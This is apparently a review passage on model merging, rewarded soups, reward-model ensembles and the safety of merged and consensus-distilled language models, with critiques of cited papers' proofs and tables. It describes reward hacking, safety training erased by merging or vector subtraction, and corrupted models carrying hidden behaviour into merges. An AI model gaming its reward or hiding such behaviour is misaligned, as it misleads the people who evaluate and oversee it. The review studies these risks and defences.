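Nearly all of the improvement came with the first four experts. The later declines are about as large as the variation between random seeds, so they are weak evidence that extra experts reduce performance. Scores on some tests kept rising. In a merge of science, finance and medical experts based on Llama 3.1 8B, the score for writing physics titles rose from 56.3 with three experts to 57.1 with five.

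Wang and colleagues offer several proofs of why gains level off. One treats each expert's changes as random numbers with variance σ² and correlation ρ. An equally weighted average of n experts then has

variance = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

This variance has the same form as the variance of a vote share among correlated voters, and it falls toward σ²ρ as the number of experts grows. But it concerns parameters rather than answers, so a small value only means that the merged model has moved little from the base. If ρ is 0 and the number of experts grows without limit, the average change shrinks to nothing and the merge returns the base model. The formula implies nothing about accuracy without a further assumption about how accuracy depends on the changes.

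The paper derives a limit on how many experts are worth merging from this formula. If each added expert has to lower the variance by at least Δ, the stated limit is σ²(1 − ρ)/Δ. However, going from n − 1 to n experts lowers the variance by σ²(1 − ρ)/(n(n − 1)), so the true limit is roughly the square root of the stated one. For example, if the stated limit is 100, the eleventh expert already lowers the variance by less than Δ.

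Another proof uses Gaussian width, a measure of how far a set extends in a typical direction. The set here contains the parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, and with M experts its width is

√(2ε(1/c₁ + 1/c₂ + … + 1/c_M))

where the c's are the curvatures of the loss in the directions that the experts cover. Because the square root flattens out, the paper concludes that each expert adds less than the one before. That holds if the curvatures are equal. But the paper also describes later experts as covering directions of lower curvature, and then the terms under the root grow. With curvatures of 1, 1/4 and 1/16 and 2ε = 1, the widths are 1, 2.24 and 4.58, so the third expert adds more than the second.

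A third result gives a limit on how many parameters can change before performance must decline. Calculating this limit requires the distance from the merged model to the best joint solution, which nobody knows before training a joint model.

The explanation for the proposed remedy is also questionable. The remedy raises each parameter change to a power below 1, which is meant to produce a heavy-tailed distribution, one with more extreme values. A power below 1 has the opposite effect because it brings large and small values closer together. But it also enlarges changes far below 1 (the square root of 0.0001 is 0.01), so the reported gains on several benchmarks may come from amplifying an update that averaging had diluted.

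This paper offers only thin evidence for the advice to merge experts that differ, though the advice is plausible. On physics titles, a merge of a physics expert and a chemistry expert scored 56.2 and a merge of two physics experts scored 56.1, each with a variation of 0.2. In the study of public checkpoints, gains were still growing at 12 models, though more slowly than at first. The point at which merging more models stops helping evidently depends on the models and the method.

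### How fine-tuning settings affect a merge

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, try to predict a merged model's error from the way people trained the experts. They split the error into two parts: how badly the merged model fits the training data, and how much worse it does on new data. A central term in their bound is, leaving out constants,

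η² × weighted average of Kᵢ(σᵢ² + 3bᵢζᵢ²)/mᵢ

For expert i, Kᵢ is the number of training steps, mᵢ the number of training examples, bᵢ the batch size and σᵢ² the noise in its gradients. The heterogeneity ζᵢ² measures how far its task's gradient can differ from the average over all tasks. The learning rate is η. The term bounds how much the merged model would change if one training example were different. Doubling the learning rate quadruples the term, doubling the steps doubles it, and doubling the data halves it.

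Longer training also helps each expert fit its own task. Li and colleagues conclude that there is a best amount of training, beyond which an expert may perform better alone but worse when merged. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, likewise argue that overtraining experts harms merging. If so, common practice may pick the wrong checkpoints. *Are We Merging the Right Models?* (2026) points out that major merging benchmarks assume experts should train until their validation loss is lowest.

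Li and colleagues tested the predictions on thousands of image classifiers fine-tuned for up to 20 tasks, and on no language models.

| Change in fine-tuning or merging | Prediction for the merged model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More steps | Better, worse, or first one and then the other | Better for some networks, worse for others |
| Larger batches | Better if the learning rate is small | Better |
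| Higher learning rate | Worse beyond some point | Worse, with a complete collapse for ResNet-18 at 0.01 |
| More data per task | Better | Better |
| More tasks merged | Worse | Worse |

The results agree with the framework, but it was compatible with any result for the number of steps. The prediction about tasks seems to clash with the gains from merging more public checkpoints because the two experiments measure different things. In the image experiments, every added expert also added its own task to the test, while Hitit and colleagues used the same 16 benchmarks throughout.

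Zhang and colleagues found that higher learning rates made averaging more useful up to a point, but they averaged copies trained on the same task, where differences between copies help to cancel errors. With different tasks, the same movement away from the base model may mostly cause interference.

### Assumptions behind the predictions

Li and colleagues assume that the merged model's training loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most a constant times the squared length of the loss's gradient. This implies that every point where the gradient is zero has the lowest possible loss. The two-valley loss violates the assumption at the top of the hump, so their framework excludes the case in which an average lands on a hump. They justify the assumption by pointing to the shared base model. Sharing a base model makes such barriers less likely, but experiments on fine-tuned language models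 have found that it doesn't always prevent them.

The proof also sets the learning rate η to √(N/K), where N is the number of experts and K is their average number of steps. For 8 experts and 2,000 steps this gives 0.063, but the standard rates in the experiments were 0.001 for ResNets and 0.00001 for the vision transformer. If the rate followed this rule, η²K would equal N, and the penalty that is supposed to grow with training would stay constant. Another term in the bound does grow with the number of steps, so there may still be a best stopping point, but not for the reason given in the paper.

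ζ² describes the gradients of the tasks' losses, and editing the task vectors after training doesn't change those losses. This contradicts the further claim that TIES and DARE always tighten the bound by reducing ζ². For DARE, the claim would be false even if ζ² measured the spread of the task vectors. If three experts all change a parameter by 0.3, the spread for that parameter is zero, but after DARE with p = 0.9, one expert may have a change of 3 and the others 0. A tighter bound wouldn't guarantee a smaller error anyway, and on public language models TIES gained less than plain averaging.

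### Choosing models before merging

Neither analysis is enough to decide which existing checkpoints to merge, because both depend on quantities that are unknown for real networks, such as the smoothness of the loss or the location of the joint optimum. Li and colleagues also note that people who publish models often don't disclose their fine-tuning settings. Their framework is more useful to someone who is about to train experts and can choose the settings. It supports using small learning rates, plenty of data and checkpoints from several points in training, though this advice still needs testing on language models.

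Other diagnostics have narrower uses. Lu and colleagues propose comparing the curvatures of the tasks' losses to predict whether a merge that takes curvature into account will beat one that doesn't. They tested this on image models, and the better method may still produce a bad model. Song and Zheng describe a study that looked for properties of models that predict a successful merge. Only 46.7% of the useful properties were the same from one merging method to another, and the direction of their effect agreed 55.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

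Trying out merges is therefore still the most dependable approach. Averaging takes little computation, so most of the computation goes into testing. As with greedy soups, the final choice needs to be tested on questions not used in the search.

None of the three main studies compares its merged models with a model trained on all the tasks' data together, or with an ensemble of the same experts. Hitit and colleagues compare theirs with the base model and single checkpoints, Wang and colleagues with the base model and single experts, and Li and colleagues with other merges. Merging twelve public checkpoints can add about one point to a base model's score with very little compute, but these experiments don't show how much more joint training on the same data, or an ensemble of the same checkpoints, could have added with more compute.

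## Experiments with models trained on different rewards

Developers can also fine-tune copies of one model toward different goals, such as helpful answers and harmless ones, and then combine the copies. Each goal usually has its own reward model, the kind of scoring function that developers use in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Training then adjusts the language model to maximise

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

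where the distance measures how much the model's output probabilities have changed, and β sets how heavily that counts. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes this as the usual way to stop the model from drifting too far.

The direct way to combine two rewards is to train on their weighted sum, but each new weighting requires another training run, which is impractical if every user wants a different balance.

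### Rewarded soups

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) proposed training only one copy of a model per reward, all from the same starting point, and then averaging the copies' weights. With two rewards, varying λ, the second copy's share of the average, from 0 to 1 gives a range of trade-offs with no further training. Users can set λ to match the balance they want or try several values on test prompts.

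The method relies on two hypotheses. The first, linear mode connectivity applied to rewards, is that the averaged model scores at least as high on every reward as the weighted average of the copies' scores. The second is that the soups are Pareto-optimal among the models that the same training procedure could reach.

The first can hold when the second fails. Take a model with two parameters, x and y, and the rewards

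R₁ = −x² − 9y² and R₂ = −9(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

The first reward is highest at (0, 0) and the second at (1, 1). Their midpoint scores −2.5 on both rewards, which is better than the endpoints' average of −5 on each. But the point (0.9, 0.1) scores −0.9 on both, and no soup can match that. The first reward depends mostly on y and the second mostly on x, but every average of the two endpoints has x equal to y. Rame and colleagues prove that soups are optimal for quadratic rewards that curve equally in every direction. For a wider class of quadratic rewards, they bound how far soups fall short of optimal, and the bound gets looser as the rewards' curvatures differ more.

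The experiments compared soups with training on the weighted sum of the rewards in language, image and control tasks. The table gives the area between the trade-off curve and an ideal point, so lower is better.

| Task | Rewards | Soups compared with weighted-sum training |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Completeness, factual accuracy | Slightly worse (0.367 against 0.340) |
| Reddit summaries | Completeness, factual accuracy | Slightly better (1.176 against 1.186) |
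| Image captions | Two measures of word overlap, BLEU1 and ROUGE | Equal (0.140) |
| Image captions | METEOR, which also accepts synonyms, and another measure | Worse |
| Image generation | Two models of aesthetic taste | Better |
| Simulated walking | Speed, and speed with a penalty on large movements | Slightly worse |

The language experiments used LLaMA 7B and also covered question answering, film reviews and a chat assistant. For some tasks, the researchers trained only on an equal weighting of the rewards to save compute, so those tests don't show how the soups compare with training on other weightings.

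Soups did worst when the rewards conflicted. Training on METEOR lowered the other caption scores, and there the weighted sum did better than soups. Performance also fell when the researchers added a reward for detecting unsuitable images, which was inversely correlated with image quality. In a task of locating objects in pictures, training for small objects hurt accuracy on large ones, and an equal average of three specialists performed only about as well as the starting model. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that soups will probably do less well with fully opposed rewards, because the copies' weights would be further apart.

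Most of the rewards in these experiments were compatible, and no experiment used more than five. The four reward models for the chat assistant all judged whether an answer was adequate. Training the image generator on one aesthetic reward also raised its score on the other. Compatible rewards are common in the field. For example, *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports that accuracy and clarity were "highly intertwined" in training. The results are therefore little evidence of what happens when rewards conflict, such as when one company wants the model to answer a medical question and another wants it to refuse.

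In the language tests, reward models also scored the answers. If both copies had learned to exploit their reward models, a soup of them could score well on both rewards while giving people worse answers.

Weighted-sum training may also be a weak baseline. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* adjusts the reward weights during training, which consistently beat keeping them fixed. The method soon cut the weight on conciseness to about 0.2 and moved most of the difference to accuracy, which was harder to learn. A soup that matches fixed-weight training can therefore still be some way from the best available trade-off.

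### Combining next-token probabilities instead

Some later methods, such as *Bone Soups* (2025), still merge weights. Others keep the copies separate and combine their predictions as they write. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, showed why this suits models trained with a penalty on distance. Perfect training on reward Rᵢ would give each text y the probability

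pᵢ(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(Rᵢ(y)/β)

where p₀ is the starting model and ∝ means "proportional to". Multiplying these probabilities, with the weights λᵢ as exponents, gives

p₁(y)^λ₁ × … × pₙ(y)^λₙ ∝ p₀(y) × exp((λ₁R₁(y) + … + λₙRₙ(y))/β)

The geometric pool of whole texts is exactly the model that perfect training on the weighted sum of the rewards would produce, so it needs no assumption about the shape of the loss. In contrast, Shi and colleagues prove that averaging the models' parameters may miss the optimum.

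In practice the method picks one token at a time, choosing the one with the highest product of probabilities, so the exact result no longer holds. Suppose one opening leads to a reply that is either helpful or funny, scoring 1 on one reward and 0 on the other, while a second opening leads to a reply that scores 0.7 on both. If β is small, both specialists give the first opening a higher probability, because each would finish the reply in the way that scores 1 on its own reward. Multiplying their next-token probabilities therefore selects the first opening, and the finished reply averages 0.5 across the two rewards, whereas multiplying whole-text probabilities would have selected the reply that averages 0.7.

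Shi and colleagues trained versions of Llama 2 7B for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, then combined them in a token-level ensemble. With equal weights on all three goals, the ensemble scored 12.8% higher overall than a rewarded soup. It did worse than weighted-sum training at balancing harmlessness against humour, which are probably harder to reconcile. Like other token-level ensembles, it can combine models of different sizes but has to run all of them. Reward models scored the outputs here as well.

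*MAVIS* (2025) replaces the fine-tuned copies with value models, each of which predicts how well a partly written text will eventually score on one reward. It uses these predictions to raise or lower the starting model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens. The problem with the two openings remains, because both value models would predict a high score for the first. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) instead picks each block of tokens to do well under the least favourable weighting of the rewards, so nobody has to choose the weights. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) combines single-reward image generators at each step as they turn noise into a picture.

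### Between a base model and its aligned version

Interpolation can also undo some side effects of alignment. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged base models with their developers' instruction-tuned versions. They mainly studied calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. To measure it, they grouped answers by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. A model that is always 90% confident but right only 40% of the time has a calibration error of 0.5.

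The table shows results for Gemma 3 12B, where λ is the share of the instruction-tuned model. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, ToxiGen concerns toxic language, and WMDP tests hazardous knowledge. Lower scores are safer on WMDP, and higher scores are better on the other three.

| | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | IFEval | ToxiGen | WMDP |
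|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| λ = 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| λ = 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 86.4 | 56.4 |

Instruction tuning made the model far too confident. Merging the tuned model equally with the original halved the calibration error, and the merged model answered more knowledge questions correctly than either of the two. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 7B gained similarly. With a weight of λ = 0.7 on the instruction-tuned model, the Qwen merge reached 45.8%, against 43.6% and 43.1% for the two models merged. Straight-line averaging gave nearly the same results as the curved path the researchers mainly used. Extrapolating beyond the instruction-tuned model to λ = 2 lowered the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, to 10.3%.

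Hu and colleagues describe the best merges as dominating the instruction-tuned model, but this holds only for accuracy and calibration on the same benchmark. The equal merge in the table lost more than half of the improvement in instruction following. For Llama 3.1 8B, they highlight the merge at λ = 0.9. On a set of reasoning tasks, it slightly improved accuracy and cut calibration error from 0.198 to 0.074, but its IFEval score fell from 73.0% to 39.2%.

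The safety gain was even more fragile. Adding back a tenth of the base model removed 28 of the 43 points that Gemma had gained on ToxiGen. For Qwen2.5 7B it removed the whole gain, lowering the score from 82.8 to 58.1, below the base model's 60.3. Some of this may reflect how the test works. Gemma's base model and its first three merges all scored exactly 43.2, which would be a strange coincidence if the test counted toxic outputs but would make sense if the models gave the same answer to every question.

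Hazardous knowledge changed little. All nine Qwen merges scored below the base model on ToxiGen, by up to 2.5 points, and all nine Gemma merges scored above it on hazardous knowledge, by up to 2.6. These differences are small and could be noise, but they don't quite support Hu and colleagues' conclusion that no merge is less safe than the base model. They also argue that merging adds no new risk because the base models are already public. This is reasonable if the concern is someone seeking a model to misuse, but it doesn't help a developer who replaces an instruction-tuned assistant with a merge and expects it to stay as safe.

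### Ensembles of reward models

The methods so far assume the rewards are accurate. But a language model can learn to exploit mistakes in its reward model, for example by writing longer answers because the reward model scores them too highly. This is called reward hacking, and one defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of doing this:

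- the mean of the scores,
- the lowest score (worst-case optimisation),
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance between the scores.

Suppose five reward models score three replies, and the multiple is 0.5.

| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reply | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad reply that fools one model | 6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | −0.82 |
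| Bad reply that fools all five | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The mean prefers the second reply to the first, while the other two rules reject it. All three rules rank the third reply highest.

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, in place of human raters, to label pairs of answers. They then trained groups of five much smaller reward models on those labels, varying only the random seed. In some tests they flipped a quarter of the labels, because human raters often disagree.

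They first used the ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. With 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles improved the final score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, picking by the mean score eventually made the answers worse as the number of candidates grew, but the two conservative rules avoided this. In reinforcement learning, those rules also required a small distance penalty of 0.01 to avoid a decline. A single reward model required a penalty 20 times larger, and its final performance suffered.

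Running several large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one network three output layers, each producing its own score, and found that this worked about as well as three separate reward models. WARM, a 2024 method, averages the reward models' weights, so only one model has to run. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), this kind of averaging makes scores more reliable on unfamiliar text. However, a single averaged model gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalise. If the original models' weights are close together, the averaged model's score should be near the mean of their scores, and taking the mean is the least cautious of Coste and colleagues' three rules.

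### Errors that the reward models share

Coste and colleagues' test is easier in one respect because a large model stands in for human judgment. Whatever that model scores highly counts as good, so a bias it passes on to the small models doesn't count as an error. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on human preferences instead and reached a less hopeful conclusion.

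Researchers pretrained five versions of a language model from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. They disagreed much more about which of many candidate answers was best, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. For both summaries and chat, two models from different pretraining runs chose different answers from 16 candidates more than half the time.

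Ensembles of reward models were more useful when their members came from separate pretraining runs. On Reddit summaries, a larger reward model compared the highest-scoring answer with an ordinary one. The highest-scoring answer won 85.3% of the time when a single reward model did the scoring, 87.3% with five that shared a pretraining run and 90% with five from separate runs. As with averaged weights, a shared start makes the members less independent. WARM also has this limitation because, as Eisenstein and colleagues note, it averages only models fine-tuned from one pretrained model.

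Reward hacking persisted even when the reward models were pretrained separately. In reinforcement learning with this more diverse ensemble, the share of chat answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the chance of errors. Every model in the ensemble rewarded these changes, so penalising disagreement wouldn't have helped.

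Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the ensemble members extrapolate in the same wrong way on text far from their training data. Reinforcement learning keeps moving the model's outputs toward such text. The shared errors also make the problem hard to measure. A prompted PaLM 2 model, used as a judge that hadn't seen the preference data, found more reward hacking than the larger reward model trained on that data.

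*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains part of the benefit. It bounds the damage from a faulty reward by the average distance between that reward and the true one, and uses this bound to prove how quickly averaging reward models reduces hacking. But the distance is averaged over the starting model's outputs, so a kind of answer that the starting model almost never writes barely affects it, even if training later makes that answer common.

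Taking the mean also gives poor protection against errors that only some members make. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes a model in training that quickly found answers that fooled part of an ensemble, which was enough to raise the average. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) studies how the correlation of errors affects such ensembles, and counts shared failures as a limit even for members with different pretraining.

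Using models from several developers should make shared errors less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen3 4B model on maths problems, rewarding it when four evaluators gave a high probability to "Yes" when judging its solutions. The evaluators were the model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The reward was a plain average that included the model's judgement of its own work, so a stricter rule might have delayed the decline. The researchers could detect the decline only because maths problems have known answers.

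## Experiments on the safety of merged and consensus-trained models

A developer who merges a chat assistant with a specialist maths model wants the result to have the specialist's skill and still refuse harmful requests as the assistant did. Published results differ on how well this works, partly because the tests used different kinds of models, different weightings of those models in the merge, and different prompts.

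### Whether a merge keeps its members' safety training

Hammoud and colleagues gave an early warning about merging in a 2024 paper subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) summarises the paper as finding that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result unsafe. *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes the finding more broadly, saying that merged models can become highly misaligned even when every member is safe. The Hammoud paper's subtitle fits the narrower description better.

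In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), ten merges, each of two task-specific models with aligned bases, complied with almost none of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. But the requests were undisguised, and refusing such requests is probably the easiest part of safety training to keep. Deliberately corrupted models are a harder case. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that they can carry hidden behaviour into a merge even if each one behaves safely on its own.

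The weight given to each model also affects safety. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues found in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* that adding some of the parameter changes from an aligned model made specialist models safer and kept them useful. Subtracting those changes has the opposite effect, and Song and Zheng warn that people could use this to remove a model's safety training. Even a small weight can reduce safety. Hu and colleagues found that adding back a tenth of the base model removed most of Gemma's gain on a toxicity test, a loss that a test of hazardous knowledge alone would not have shown.

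### Restricting changes that affect safety

Roy and colleagues propose a method called AlignMerge, which builds safety into the merge itself. It starts from an instruction-tuned model and looks for a change to its weights that keeps three quantities small:

- the distance from the other models' task vectors,
- movement in the directions that most affect the model's answers to safety prompts,
- any shortfall of an alignment score below a set fraction of the starting model's score.

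The alignment score measures how cleanly the model's internal activations for safe and unsafe prompts fall into two separate clusters.

Suppose the other models' average change is 1 in each of two directions, and only the first affects safety. If the penalty for a change of δ in the first direction is 4δ², the method minimises (δ − 1)² + 4δ² there, which gives δ = 0.2. In the second direction it makes the full change of 1.

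Roy and colleagues merged an instruction-tuned model, a safety-trained model and specialists in five model families. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B. A language model acted as the judge.

| | Toxicity rate | Judge's alignment score | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned starting model | 18.4% | 7.4 | 78.2 |
| Safety-trained model | 6.1% | 8.3 | 74.6 |
| First specialist | 25.8% | 6.9 | 82.4 |
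| Second specialist | 24.1% | 7.1 | 83.1 |
| Plain average | 22.7% | 7.0 | 82.0 |
| TIES | 17.6% | 7.6 | 81.5 |
| SafeMerge | 11.8% | 7.9 | 80.9 |
| MergeAlign | 10.5% | 8.0 | 81.2 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3% | 8.4 | 82.0 |

SafeMerge uses the safety-trained model's changes in any layer where the direction of the specialist's changes is too different. Roy and colleagues describe MergeAlign as a method that chooses the merging weights using synthetic safety data. They credit it to Hammoud and colleagues, but Thakkar and colleagues use the same name for their simpler method.

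The plain average was nearly as toxic as the specialists. AlignMerge was much safer and followed instructions just as well. Across the other four families, its toxicity rate averaged 8.9%, compared with 23.4% for plain averaging. It also had the highest alignment score of any merge, but this is weaker evidence than the toxicity rate and the judge's ratings because the method optimises that score directly.

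It is less clear why the method works. Removing the second term raised the toxicity rate to 14.7%, even though that term pulls the merge toward the starting model, which has a higher rate of 18.4%. Removing the third term raised the rate to 13.9%, which is also hard to explain because that term is zero for any model with an alignment score at least as high as the starting model's 0.62, and the merge made without it already scored 0.71. Some of the gain may come from the merging weights, since AlignMerge gives more weight to members with higher alignment scores. Comparing AlignMerge with an ordinary average that uses the same weights would help separate these effects.

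### When refusal survives and grading does not

Choudhary and colleagues tested whether a merged model can keep two safety skills at once. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 3 1B to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm and another to refuse jailbreaks. They merged the two copies with equal weights using four methods, including SLERP, which averages along an arc instead of a straight line.

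| | Harm graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Refusal model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merged models refused almost as many jailbreaks as the refusal model but lost most or all of their ability to grade harm. Choudhary and colleagues interpret this as a loss of harm recognition, but the low scores may partly reflect the format of the answers. Random guessing among the four harm levels would be right about 25% of the time, so a model that scores below 1% is probably not giving grades at all. The merged models may still recognise harm but refuse to answer instead of grading it.

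The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, so they weren't cancelling each other out. However, the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector in every layer, and the researchers argue that it overwhelmed the grading vector. When the two vectors had opposite signs for a parameter, TIES kept the refusal model's sign 73.5% of the time. The refusal model had also trained on about 262,000 examples, compared with 9,000 for the grading model.

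To test this explanation, they retrained the refusal model on only 9,000 examples. Large weight changes became about 40 times rarer, but the plain average still graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly. With DARE and TIES, grading improved to 20.0% and refusal fell to 29.2%. These results support the explanation for DARE with TIES, but not for plain averaging. Equal weighting halves both task vectors, and half of the grading vector might be too little to produce grades even without the refusal vector. Merging the grading model with the unmodified starting model would test this.

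The plain average behaved like the toxic specialists in Roy and colleagues' test, but like the refusal model in this one. The difference may come from which models were merged. Here the refusal model's changes outweighed the grading model's, and in Roy and colleagues' test the specialists' changes may have outweighed the safety-trained model's. The choice of test prompts also matters, because a developer who tried only jailbreaks on the merged Gemma models would have concluded that safety training survives merging well.

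### Learning only what several data sources teach

Merging combines everything the members learned, wanted or not. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, try to keep only what several sources of training data have in common. Their method, multi-source consensus distillation, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the base model, called a teacher, on each source's data.
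2. Write a new answer to every prompt in the data, choosing each token by a rule that combines the teachers' probabilities.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model, called the student, on the new answers.

The student takes no more compute to run than one teacher, and it never trains on the sources' original answers. The method assumes that more sources teach the useful behaviour than teach any one harmful behaviour. Using it doesn't require knowing which sources are harmful or what the harm is.

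Narang and colleagues define three rules for the second step. The minimum rule gives each token the lowest probability that any teacher gives it. The base-relative minimum changes the base model's probability for a token only if every teacher raises it or every teacher lowers it, and then applies the smallest of their changes. The quorum rule gives each token the q-th highest of the teachers' probabilities, so a token scores well only if at least q teachers give it a high probability. All three rules then rescale the results to sum to one.

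In this invented example, both teachers have learned to tell jokes, but only the first has learned to give harmful advice.

| Next token | Base model | Teacher 1 | Teacher 2 | Plain average | Minimum | Base-relative minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts a joke | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Starts harmful advice | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Anything else | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

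Averaging keeps half of the first teacher's increase in harmful advice, while the other two rules remove nearly all of it. The small increase that remains under those two rules comes from rescaling, which can do much more harm when the teachers agree on very little, as in the copyright example. These rules therefore lack the risk limit that consensus sampling has.

### What the students kept and lost

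The first experiment was artificial. Two sources taught Qwen3 8B to end every answer with a joke, but one also taught it to begin with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". A student trained with the minimum rule included a joke in 94.1% of 320 answers and never used either opening word.

The second experiment used subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Each source included number sequences written by a model with a hidden preference for pandas or eagles. A student trained with the base-relative rule told jokes 86% of the time, while the combined frequency of the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points above its usual level. The researchers had already removed mentions of animals from the data, so filtering for them could not have helped.

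The third experiment is closer to real use. Four teachers based on Qwen2.5 7B all learned to classify what users of a voice assistant wanted. They also learned to give medical advice, and one, two or three of the four learned to give harmful advice. The table shows how many of 80 medical answers a GPT-5 mini judge rated as bad.

| | One bad teacher | Two bad teachers | Three bad teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
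| One model trained on the pooled data | 17 | 19 | 34 |
| Average of the teachers' LoRA changes | 5 | 19 | 29 |
| Minimum rule | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Base-relative minimum | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Student of the base-relative minimum | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Quorum of three | 1 | 13 | 36 |

The students gave bad medical answers 2.5–5.0% of the time, about as often as teachers trained only on good advice. They classified 86.4–87.5% of requests correctly, compared with 65.8% for the base model. Models made by pooled training or merging classified requests just as well but kept much more of the harmful advice. With three bad teachers, the base-relative rule's rate of bad answers was 39 percentage points lower than pooled training's (95% interval 26 to 53). The test used only 16 medical prompts, so small differences in the table are unreliable. With one bad teacher, for example, the results don't establish whether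 merging or the base-relative rule leads to fewer bad answers.

Under the base-relative rule, a single good teacher can block a harmful change that the other three have in common. The result also depends on a safe base model, because the rule returns to the base model's probabilities whenever the teachers disagree. The base model gave only one bad answer in 80. If it had often given harmful advice, the rule would have tended to restore that advice.

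The students don't always match the rule that produced their training data. In another test, five of six teachers learned from bad medical advice. The base-relative rule produced 5 bad answers in 320, but its student gave 12 and told fewer jokes. Differences in the models and judges may explain part of this gap.

### How much agreement to require

Requiring every teacher to agree can also discard useful behaviour. When one of four teachers didn't teach the joke, the minimum rule produced no jokes in 128 answers. A quorum of three produced 104 jokes, and its student produced 115, again without any teacher's opening word.

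The same quorum failed in the medical test. With one, two and three bad teachers, the model gave 1, 13 and 36 bad answers out of 80. Three bad teachers are enough to form a quorum, and the result was nearly as bad as learning from a single bad teacher alone, which gave 39 to 46 bad answers. Even two bad teachers did considerable harm, because the third vote only has to come from a good teacher that happens to rate the next word as plausible. To be safe and useful, a quorum must be larger than the number of sources that share a harm, but no larger than the number that teach the useful behaviour. A developer who doesn't know which sources are harmful has to guess how many share a harm.

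Different wording can also hide agreement. When one teacher introduced its joke with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", the minimum rule kept only 5 jokes in 128 answers. Narang and colleagues raised the count to 111 by having each teacher write a few possible continuations and counting similar ones as support for each other. But the software compared only the two labels, not the jokes. Recognising that two differently worded pieces of medical advice agree would be much harder.

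### Consensus sampling on language models

Narang and colleagues also tested consensus sampling, which accepts or rejects whole answers. They assumed that only one teacher was safe and allowed 20 attempts per request. The method was safe in these tests mainly because it abstained. It gave no bad medical answers, but it returned only two of 80 answers with one bad teacher and one of 80 with two or three. In the test with opening words, where it had 64 attempts, it abstained on every request.

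It did better at classification, where it answered about 90% of requests, and about 88% of those answers were correct. The models probably overlapped more because the answers were short and had a fixed format. It still classified a smaller share of all requests correctly than the token-by-token rules did.

The number of teachers assumed to be safe made a large difference. When one teacher was bad and the researchers correctly assumed that three were safe, consensus sampling returned 78 of the 80 medical answers, and only one was bad. A bad teacher could no longer block an answer that all the good ones were likely to give. However, the good teachers had all learned from the same examples, so they probably agreed more than models from different developers would.

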